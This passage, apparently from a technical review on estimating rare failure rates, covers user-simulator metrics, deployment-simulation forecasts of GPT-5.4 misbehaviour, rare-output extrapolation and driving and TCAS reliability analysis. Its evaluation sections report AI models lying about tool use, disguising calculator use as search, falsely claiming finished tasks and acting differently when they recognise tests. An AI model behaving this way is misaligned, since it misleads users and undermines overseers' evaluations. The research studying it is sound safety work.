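Several research groups have developed scores for how closely a simulated user resembles a real one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such scores detect deliberately planted defects. They started from recorded sessions in which people worked with agents on products such as web apps and games. A language model then replayed each user twice, once normally and once with one of ten defects, such as pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, favouring one agent or approving broken work.

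Three existing sets of metrics, SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, caught six, five and six of the ten defects respectively. None caught favouritism towards one agent, although it changed how the agents ranked. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users instructed to approve broken work than for unmodified ones. If a test counts the user's approval as success, a simulated user that approved a fifth of all broken results would lower the measured failure rate by a fifth.

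The researchers' own metrics caught all ten defects, but they had designed those metrics in response to these gaps. Their criterion was also lenient, because a defect counted as caught if just one metric reliably scored the defective replays lower on average. For early stopping, the metric that caught the defect scored the normal replay higher in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. When half the replays in a group approved broken work, their best measure of group behaviour did no better than chance at telling that group from an unmodified one, so a simulated user with an intermittent defect could pass that check.

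### Regenerating replies in recorded conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use has real conversations to draw on and may not need a simulated user. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model X will misbehave, based on conversations with its predecessor Y:

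1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then have a grading model label each reply for every category on the resulting list.
4. Use the share of replies in each category as the forecast, written r(X→Y).
5. After release, apply the same graders to X's real replies and compare the rates.

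Each simulated episode ends after one reply, before the user has to respond, so the tester does not need the user model u. Log replay in driving is most reliable in the first moments for the same reason. The resulting rate is per reply, not per conversation. The earlier part of each conversation also contains Y's replies, which X might not have given. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

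The method also makes the test harder for the model to recognise. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, which would bias the failure rate even if the user messages were realistic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4

In the main trial, Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, so the trial was still blinded. The table shows six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies.

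| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The team's first hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, a log-likelihood that gives common behaviours the most weight, was slightly worse. The simulation would have scored better than the old rates if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have trailed them by much more if lying about tools were excluded. Twenty categories with such unequal weights are too few to settle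 which method is better.

To test a second hypothesis, the team compared the simulation with forecasts based on OpenAI's usual test prompts, which are selected because they caused trouble before. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

The simulation looks better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the old rates in eight of them. But this selection guarantees that the old rates are wrong by at least that factor, and a developer cannot know in advance which categories will change. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, across three model releases, is also less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so even the old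 rates correlate well with the new ones. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates on a logarithmic scale is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The rate was forecast to fall steeply, but it tripled. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 would contain only about three cases, so chance could explain an error of a factor of two or three, but not 21.

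### Splitting the error in two

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own real conversations. If r(5.4) is the real rate, the forecast error splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right compares the same simulated model in old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in what people ask and in the earlier replies. The other factor compares simulated and real replies in the same population of conversations, so it measures how well the simulation reproduces the real environment, including tools. The two factors can offset each other. For example, if one is 3 and the other is 1/3, their product is 1 and the forecast is correct by luck.

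The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that in real use, and they have since changed it. Before a release, a developer can run a similar check by having the current model regenerate replies in its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its known ones.

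Changes in the conversations still matter. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may have contributed. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a sample from a longer period.

Tools are harder to reproduce than other parts of the environment. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and network services that have since changed, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool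 responses and read-only access to network services.

A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This is good evidence that typical tool responses were realistic but, like the usual checks of traffic models, it provides little information about rare responses, which matter here because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

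### Using public conversations

Outside testers cannot access a company's private conversations. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

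This experiment changes the nominal model while keeping the system under test and the graders the same, and the moderate loss of accuracy is encouraging for ordinary chat. However, this loss is an average, and accuracy differs greatly between behaviours. In a related analysis with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain few situations in which an agent could, for example, falsely report that it has finished a long task.

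### Extrapolating to rare outputs

Deployment simulation counts failures directly, so it has the same difficulty with rare events as crude Monte Carlo. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million.

Importance sampling can help when the tester keeps the user's message fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a harmful reply more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then reweights the replies to reflect the original model's probabilities. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies; 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. *Estimating Rare Events in Language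 Models with Proper Evaluation* also works with internal activations, because text is discrete, which makes it hard to sample with standard rare-event methods.

This calculation needs no assumption about users when the message is fixed. The likelihood ratio contains only the probabilities that the two versions of the model assign to each word, which the tester can compute exactly, so the main remaining source of systematic error is the judge that decides which replies are harmful. An estimated rate for real use, however, depends heavily on assumptions about users. Angell and colleagues reworded each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that kept the meaning, without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the most dangerous rewording.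 If one user in 1,000 chose that rewording and everyone else used the original, the overall probability would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 200 times the original figure.

In a longer conversation, the tester also needs a simulated user. If importance sampling changes only the agent, the simulated user's factors u cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The estimate is then unbiased for conversations with that simulated user, who may be more polite than real users or give more complete answers.

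Another approach extrapolates from a small set of messages to a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a message's elicitation probability p as its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. They use extreme value theory to forecast the highest p among n messages. If the tail of the distribution of p has the shape they assume, −ln p for the message with the highest p falls as a power of n, so its graph on logarithmic scales is a straight line. They fit this line to the ten messages with the highest p in the test set and extend it to larger n.

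Suppose the most dangerous message in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of messages, p is 0.002 for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 0.017 for the most dangerous in 100,000. A test with one reply to each of 1,000 such messages would probably have found no failures.

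Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they extrapolated from 900 messages to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 messages, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The estimates by Angell and colleagues can replace this measure.

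The extrapolation also assumes that test messages and later messages come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one set of messages written by a language model, and did not study changes in the distribution. Angell and colleagues likewise split their reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the set they were predicting. Real users may change their requests when a new model can do more, and people who want harmful answers may adapt to its refusals. Suppose that after release, one message in 10,000 is of a new kind that causes a failure 10% of the time. This adds 10⁻⁵ failures per message, or 10,000 per billion messages. A test set collected before release would contain no such messages, so the line fitted to its ten most dangerous messages would not account for them.

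## Measuring how much the estimate moves when the model changes

Every nominal model contains numbers that someone had to estimate or assume, such as the spread of a sensor error or how often drivers brake hard. Some of them barely affect the failure probability, while a 5% error in others can triple it. Testers can often identify which numbers matter most without running new simulations.

### A derivative from failures already simulated

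Let θ be one parameter of the nominal model p(x; θ). Changing θ changes how probable each episode is, but not whether it ends in failure. The derivative of the failure probability P is therefore

dP/dθ = ∫ 1[x ∈ A] (∂p/∂θ) dx = ∫ 1[x ∈ A] (∂ log p/∂θ) p(x; θ) dx

Dividing by P turns the right-hand side into an average over failures:

d log P/dθ = E[∂ log p(x; θ)/∂θ | x ∈ A]

Statisticians call ∂ log p/∂θ the score function. A tester computes it for each stored failure and averages the results, weighting them by the likelihood ratios if the runs came from importance sampling. The method in the 2016 paper *High-Dimensional Stochastic Design Optimization by Adaptive-Sparse Polynomial Dimensional Decomposition* differentiates only the density, so it works even though failure is a yes-or-no outcome.

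*Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) describes two limits of this method for engineering models in general. First, the parameter must affect only the density. If a wetness setting both increases sensor errors and lengthens braking distances in the simulator, the formula captures only the change in sensor errors. Second, any difficulty in estimating P also affects the derivative, so a sampler that missed one kind of failure will leave it out of the average too.

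In the toy problem, where x is normal and failure means x > 5, the score for the mean is x, and its average over failures is 5.2. The score for the logarithm of the standard deviation is x² − 1, and its average is 26. Ten thousand importance samples centred on 5 estimate the second average with a standard error of about 0.04. Each average is the derivative of log P with respect to its parameter, so multiplying it by the size of a change in that parameter predicts the change in log P.

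| Change to the nominal model | Predicted factor | True factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raised from 0 to 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Standard deviation raised by 5% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Standard deviation raised by 10% | 12 | 9.6 |
| Standard deviation raised by 50% | 37,000 | 1,500 |

The prediction is good for small changes but far too high for the largest. The derivative also shows that the tester has to know the standard deviation to within about 2.7% to keep the failure probability within a factor of two.

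For an episode with many time steps, the log density is a sum over steps, so the score is too. Suppose a traffic model assigns a probability to each action, and a tester multiplies the probability of hard braking by c at every step and rescales the other probabilities to compensate. If hard braking is rare, the derivative of log P with respect to log c is roughly the average number of hard-braking steps in a failing episode. If that number is three, doubling the frequency of hard braking multiplies the failure probability by about eight.

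The tester can also test an assumption of independence by taking the derivative at a parameter value of zero. Suppose an episode has 100 independent standard normal errors and fails when their sum exceeds 50, which again has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The score for a correlation between successive errors is the sum of the products of neighbouring errors, and its average over failures is about 26. A correlation of only 0.05 should therefore raise the failure probability by a factor of 3.6, and the true factor is 3.4. The tester can therefore use stored failures to detect that persistence matters, even if the simulated errors had none.

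### Reweighting stored runs to another model

For larger changes, the tester can recompute the failure probability under an alternative nominal model p′. If the N stored runs came from a distribution q, the estimate is

P̂′ = (1/N) Σ w_i, with w_i = p′(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the failing runs

*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) describes this for crude Monte Carlo runs, where q is the original nominal model, and calls it "reverse" importance sampling. The simulator need not run again, because the stored runs already show which values of x lead to failure.

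The precision depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The effective sample size among failures is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single run dominates. It follows from the variance formula that Lemaître and colleagues give that the relative standard error is √(1/n_eff − 1/N). In the toy problem, about 5,000 of the 10,000 importance samples fail, with an effective sample size of 1,500 under the nominal model. Reweighting them to a standard deviation of 1.1 gives the correct 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ with an effective sample size of 1,800 and a standard error of 2.1%.

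### Where reweighting breaks down

Lemaître and colleagues require that the original distribution can produce every value the alternative can, and that the weights have finite variance. The first condition fails for the Michigan action tables if the alternative includes braking harder than 4 m/s², since no stored run contains it. The second fails for crude Monte Carlo runs from a normal distribution if the alternative has a standard deviation at least 1.41 times as large, or a heavier tail, such as a Laplace or Student-t.

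The stored runs may not cover the alternative model even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose that the toy system also fails when x is below −6, which adds only 0.3% to the nominal failure probability. The importance samples centred on 5 contain no such failures. If the true mean is −1 instead of 0, failures above 5 and failures below −6 swap probabilities, so the total failure probability stays the same, but the reweighted estimate falls by a factor of about 290. Its effective sample size of about 1,300 and standard error of under 3% don't reveal the error, but new runs aimed at the alternative model would.

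Long episodes cause a different problem, because the weight is a product with one factor per time step. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. The table shows the approximate effective sample size of 1,000 failures from crude Monte Carlo when the alternative model raises the standard deviation of a normal disturbance at every step. The calculation assumes that most individual disturbances have little effect on whether the episode fails.

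| Time steps | Standard deviation 5% higher | Standard deviation 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 | 978 |
| 100 | 590 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 |

At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes of driving. Over that many steps, estimates of the derivative are much more reliable than reweighted failure rates, because the derivative uses the sum of the per-step scores, while reweighting uses the product of the per-step weights. If failure depends on the sum of 1,000 errors, 1,000 failures still give an estimate of 26 for the sensitivity to the errors' common standard deviation, with a standard error of about 1.4.

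Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, reweight stored driving simulations to many resampled parameter values. They warn that the likelihood ratios can become extremely large when the parameters are very uncertain. They regard this as a sign that the model is unreliable, but long episodes alone can also cause it.

One way to avoid the product is to reweight by a single summary of the episode. Griffith, Edwards and colleagues (2013) do this for simulated encounters between aircraft in *Due Regard Encounter Model Version 1.0*. If an analyst expects a different distribution of horizontal miss distance from the one the model generates, they weight each encounter by the expected density of its miss distance divided by the simulated density. This keeps the weights stable, but it assumes that encounters with the same miss distance have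 the same distribution of other features under both models.

### Varying several parameters, or the whole model

A derivative describes the effect of one parameter near one value, while global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters over their plausible ranges and divides the resulting variation among them. The most common measure, the Sobol' index, is the share of the output's variance that disappears on average once a parameter is known. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) cites an earlier study that applied such indices to failure probabilities. If an analyst estimates the toy problem's mean and standard deviation from 200 observations, uncertainty in the standard deviation accounts for about 93% of the variance in log P, and uncertainty in the mean accounts for 7%. More data would therefore help mainly by improving the estimate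 of the standard deviation.

Lemaître and colleagues compare inputs by shifting the mean or variance of each one and finding the distribution closest to the original that has the new value. A normal distribution stays normal under these shifts, while a uniform distribution becomes concentrated near its limits but never extends beyond them. If a tester has assumed that x lies between −5 and 5, the toy system's calculated failure probability will therefore stay at zero, even though the limit is the assumption that matters most.

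*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) estimates how much it would be worth to learn an input's value before making a decision. It does this by comparing the input's distribution among failures with its overall distribution, which again needs only stored runs. This approach makes more sense for a fixed but unknown quantity that someone could measure, such as a sensor's calibration error, than for another driver's next move.

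Changing one parameter at a time also does not change the form of the distribution. A tester can check the effect of the form by drawing a small share ε of episodes from another distribution r. The failure probability then becomes (1 − ε)P + εP_r, where P_r is the failure probability under r. In the toy problem, failure is 2,300 times as likely under the Student-t distribution, so drawing one episode in 1,000 from it would make the overall failure probability 3.3 times as high.

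Replacing the whole disturbance model usually requires new simulations, because the old runs rarely cover the situations the new model produces, and some traffic simulators don't provide the probabilities needed to reweight those runs. The estimated failure rate can change greatly, as it did when the Michigan researchers replaced SUMO's traffic with their action tables.

Even with a better family of distributions, the results depend heavily on the data used to fit it. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* fits its power law separately at six locations on German highways. The curves fit well at every location, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 for acceleration along the road. But the fitted parameters imply that deviations exceed ten predicted standard deviations in 0.05% of moments at one location and 0.8% at another, a 17-fold difference. A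 tester who switches to the power law should therefore also try parameters from several locations.

### When a comparison is steadier than a rate

Errors in the nominal model partly cancel when a tester compares two systems under the same model. For systems A and B,

d log(P_A/P_B)/dθ = E[score | A fails] − E[score | B fails]

The ratio of two systems' failure probabilities is stable if both systems fail in similar episodes. Suppose one system fails when x exceeds 5 and another when x exceeds 4.5. The second fails 11.9 times as often as the first under the nominal model, and 9.5 times as often if the standard deviation is 5% higher. The same change raises the first system's failure probability by a factor of 3.3.

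If two systems fail for different reasons, errors in the disturbance model don't cancel in the ratio of their failure probabilities. For example, if one fails because of hard braking and the other because of sensor errors, an error in the braking model changes the ratio by the same factor as the first system's failure probability, and can reverse the ranking.

Running both systems on the same simulated episodes also reduces simulation uncertainty, because only episodes with different outcomes affect the difference. This makes small differences measurable, but they may still change if the disturbance model changes.

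### Aircraft encounter models and the risk ratio

Aviation engineers have relied on such comparisons since the 1980s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. To test it, engineers use an encounter model, which generates the flight paths of two aircraft during roughly the last minute before they pass each other. They count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

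The standard measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision | encounter, with the system) / P(near collision | encounter, without it)

A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 10% means that the system prevents a net 90% of near collisions. The ratio does not depend on how often encounters occur.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters from a new US model and compared the results with earlier ones from two other models, one from the American research organisation MITRE and one based on European radar data. Each entry gives the risk ratio for version 7.0, then for version 7.1.

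| Encounter model | Both aircraft follow TCAS | One pilot ignores TCAS | Other aircraft has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2008 | 1.61%, 1.59% | 9.85%, 9.61% | 12.46%, 12.29% |
| European | 2.0%, 2.0% | 23.1%, 20.2% | 23.1%, 22.1% |
| MITRE | 2.3%, 2.3% | 9.0%, 7.7% | 9.3%, 9.8% |

Without TCAS, the US model produced about seven times as many near collisions per flight hour as the European one, mainly because encounters were more frequent. The ratios of risk with TCAS to risk without it vary much less, but still differ between the models by up to a factor of 2.3. Katz and colleagues repeat an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and 62 if both do. These figures match the 2008 US model. The European model would give about 4 and 50.

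Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference to level flight. TCAS has more trouble with aircraft that are climbing or descending, and 60% to 75% of aircraft in the US encounters flew level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. They found that the risk ratio against an aircraft without TCAS was 10.81% if that aircraft flew level and 16.10% if it did not. Reweighting these figures to the European shares gives only 13% to 14%, well short of 23.1%, so most of the gap probably comes from other differences, such as how sharply aircraft manoeuvre or what the equipped aircraft is doing.

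Version 7.1 does at least as well in eight of the nine comparisons, so the choice between versions is mostly stable. The exception is the MITRE model with an unequipped aircraft. This may be partly because the older studies tested only one of the two changes that make up version 7.1. But the European model showed an improvement with only that change, so the encounter model matters too.

The very small improvement from 1.61% to 1.59% is measurable because both versions faced the same encounters. Per billion flight hours, upgrading would prevent 11.8 near collisions that version 7.0 allows and cause 0.67 that version 7.0 avoids. A much larger difference is more likely to hold under other models. For example, *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) found that advising pilots only to change speed gave risk ratios 6 to 69 times as high as advising them to climb,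 descend or turn.

Engineers also split the risk ratio into unresolved near collisions, which happen with or without the system, and induced ones, which happen only with it. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) applies the same split to pilots who avoid each other by sight. The split helps show how far model errors will cancel, because unresolved cases come from encounters that also count in the denominator, whereas induced cases come from encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. For TCAS version 7.0, induced cases made up 19% of the risk ratio when both pilots followed TCAS and 46% when one ignored it. The risk ratio when one pilot ignores TCAS therefore depends more on how the model represents encounters that would have been harmless without the system.

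### Variables the model leaves out

All of these methods vary something already in the model. They cannot detect a missing variable, such as the unmodelled error in the toy problem, because a score can only be computed for a variable the model includes. Reweighting has the same limitation, because the stored runs do not show how the system would respond to the missing disturbance.

In the TCAS simulations by Espindle and colleagues, pilots either followed an instruction after five seconds or ignored it. Between 2001 and 2005, European monitoring of real flights found that unexpectedly many pilots did the opposite of the intended response. Some climbed faster instead of more slowly when they heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Varying the simulated delay or the share of pilots who ignore TCAS could not have revealed this error. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced the instruction with "Level off,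 level off".

The encounter models had similar gaps. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) report in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that the first US model, from 1984, included only vertical motion. Later models added turns but allowed only one manoeuvre per aircraft in each dimension, although radar tracks often showed several. Varying every parameter of the 1984 model would not have shown a tester what happens when an aircraft turns.

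Adding every conceivable variable and dependency is impractical because each one needs data. Kochenderfer and colleagues compared versions of a model of how aircraft change speed, height and direction. The version without dependencies between variables had 16 parameters, and the one with every possible dependency had 7.7 million. A version with 9,296 parameters scored best on a statistical measure that balances fit against complexity. Researchers can use this score to choose among dependencies between recorded variables, but they still have to decide which variables to record.

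## Including uncertainty about fitted parameters in the interval

The derivatives in the previous section measure how much the failure probability would change if a parameter were wrong. The parameter's likely error depends on how much data was used to fit it, and an interval around the estimated failure probability should reflect both. An interval that covers only simulation uncertainty can miss the true value almost every time, even if the disturbance model has exactly the right form.

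### Input uncertainty and simulation uncertainty

Let θ̂ be the fitted parameters and P̂ the failure probability estimated from N runs. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times with new data and new simulations, the variance of P̂ would be

Var(P̂) = Var(E[P̂ | θ̂]) + E[Var(P̂ | θ̂)]

The term Var(E[P̂ | θ̂]) is the input uncertainty. E[P̂ | θ̂] is the exact failure probability under the fitted model, so it varies only because a different data set would have given a different fit. The other term, the simulation uncertainty, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Only more data reduces the input uncertainty. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, point out that leaving out either term understates the total error, and that comparing the two shows whether more simulation is worthwhile.

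In the toy problem, where x is normal and failure means x > 5, log P changes by 5.2 per unit of the mean and by 26 per unit of the log standard deviation. With n observations, the estimates of these parameters have standard errors of 1/√n and 1/√(2n), so the relative standard error of P is about √(5.2² + 26²/2)/√n, or 19/√n. This is 0.19 for 10,000 observations. Using 10,000 importance samples adds a relative simulation error of 0.024, which contributes less than 2% of the total variance.

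### Bootstrapping without new simulations

The 2019 study by Huang and colleagues estimates the input uncertainty from simulations the tester has already run:

1. Fit the nominal model to the n recorded observations, run N simulations from a sampling distribution q, and store the results.
2. Draw n observations from the recorded data with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
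3. Refit the model to this resampled data to get new parameters θ̂_b.
4. Reweight the stored failures to the refitted model, as in the previous section, to get a new failure probability P̂_b.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the P̂_b as the interval.

The method works because the refitted parameters scatter around θ̂ about as widely as θ̂ scatters around the true parameters. Reweighting the existing simulations avoids the ten million new runs needed to simulate each of 1,000 refits 10,000 times.

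A parametric version of step 2 draws the new data from the fitted model instead of from the recordings. It works better than the plain bootstrap when there is very little data. When the researchers fitted an exponential distribution to ten observations, nominal 95% intervals for its mean contained the true value 84.7% of the time with the plain bootstrap and 92.2% with the parametric one. With 100 observations, both were close to 95%.

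The researchers then tested the full method on the toy problem, with 10,000 importance samples and 1,000 refits. They repeated the experiment 10,000 times to see how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true failure probability.

| Observations | Coverage, simulation uncertainty only | Coverage, input uncertainty included | Average width, simulation only | Average width, input included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
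| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

These figures are easy to check by hand. With 10,000 observations, a relative standard error of 0.19 gives an interval width of 2 × 1.96 × 0.19 × 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, close to the reported 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The simulation-only interval has poor coverage because it extends only about 4.7% to either side of the estimate, and an error with a standard deviation of 19% falls within that range only about one time in five.

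Running more simulations lowers the coverage of the simulation-only interval. A million importance samples would shrink the interval to a tenth of its width without bringing the estimate any closer to the truth, so coverage with 10,000 observations would fall from 19% to about 2%.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated automated car, using 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 m/s. They fitted exponential distributions to the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, and ran 100,000 importance samples. Including input uncertainty raised the upper confidence limit on the crash probability by a factor of about 1.5. The correction is modest because the mean of an exponential distribution can be estimated to within about 0.9% from 12,304 observations.

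Reweighting is unreliable for long episodes. Xie and colleagues instead simulate at a limited number of parameter settings and fit a metamodel, a smooth surface that predicts the result at any other setting. The bootstrap then uses the surface's predictions, and the final interval accounts for their error.

### An interval from 63 hours of driving

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, applied the same reuse of runs to kernel density estimates, which have no fixed set of parameters. Their data came from the same 63 hours of driving as the exposure counts given earlier, and the system under test was a simple adaptive cruise control. They used 10,000 importance samples and 1,000 bootstrap refits for each type of situation.

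| Situation | Crash probability | Standard error from limited data | Standard error from limited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle slows down | 0.0073 | 0.0015 | 0.00013 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0.0019 | 0.0014 | 0.00009 |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 0.0092 | 0.0051 | 0.00013 |

The error from limited data is 11 to 38 times the error from limited simulation. For cut-ins, the data error is so large that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, extends below zero. Taking percentiles of the bootstrap results avoids this.

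The crash rate per hour is the exposure e times the crash probability P. If the two estimates are independent, its variance is

Var(eP) = e²·Var(P) + P²·Var(e) + Var(e)·Var(P)

The uncertainty in the crash probability accounts for 93% to 98% of this variance, so counting encounters more precisely would hardly help.

However, the exposure counts show that encounters cluster. The standard error for slowing lead vehicles would be 0.57 per hour if encounters were independent, but the actual variation from hour to hour gives 1.2. The standard error for cut-ins is also about twice what independence implies. The bootstrap resampled encounters one at a time, as if they were independent, so its standard errors may also be too small. Resampling whole drives or drivers would account for the clustering, although there are only 20 drivers.

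The bootstrap also measures scatter, not bias. As in the later comparison with normalizing flows, kernel smoothing raised the estimated crash probabilities when there were fewer data. Missing a rare case can bias the estimate downward. After about 37 hours, a single encounter in which the car approached a much slower vehicle visibly raised the estimate for that category. An interval computed from the first 36 hours would have been based on data with no such case.

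### The posterior predictive failure probability

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over the parameters and combines it with the data D to give a posterior distribution p(θ | D), which describes how plausible each parameter value is. Each value implies a failure probability P(θ), so the posterior gives a whole distribution of failure probabilities. Its average is the posterior predictive failure probability, which *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) calls the robust failure probability:

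P̃ = ∫ P(θ) p(θ | D) dθ

For rare failures, P̃ is usually higher than the probability at the best-fitting parameters. If the toy problem's standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05, the failure probability is either 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ or 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. The average is 5.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1.8 times the figure for a standard deviation of 1. The average is higher because the failure probability is a convex function of the standard deviation, so increasing the standard deviation changes the probability more than decreasing it by the same amount. For a normal disturbance, the function is convex whenever the threshold is more than 1.41 standard deviations from the mean, but it may not be convex when failures are common.

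The next table gives the full calculation for a sample with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior treats all values of the mean and of the log standard deviation as equally likely. The predictive distribution is then a slightly widened Student-t with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Observations | Predictive failure probability | Ratio to the best-fit figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 |
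| 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.02 |

Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, show that the best-fit figure has practical consequences when someone designs to it. Their main example is an insurer that estimates its losses from past data and holds enough capital to keep the probability of insolvency at a target α. If losses are exponential and the insurer has n past observations, the expected frequency of insolvency is

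[1 + ln(1/α)/n]⁻ⁿ

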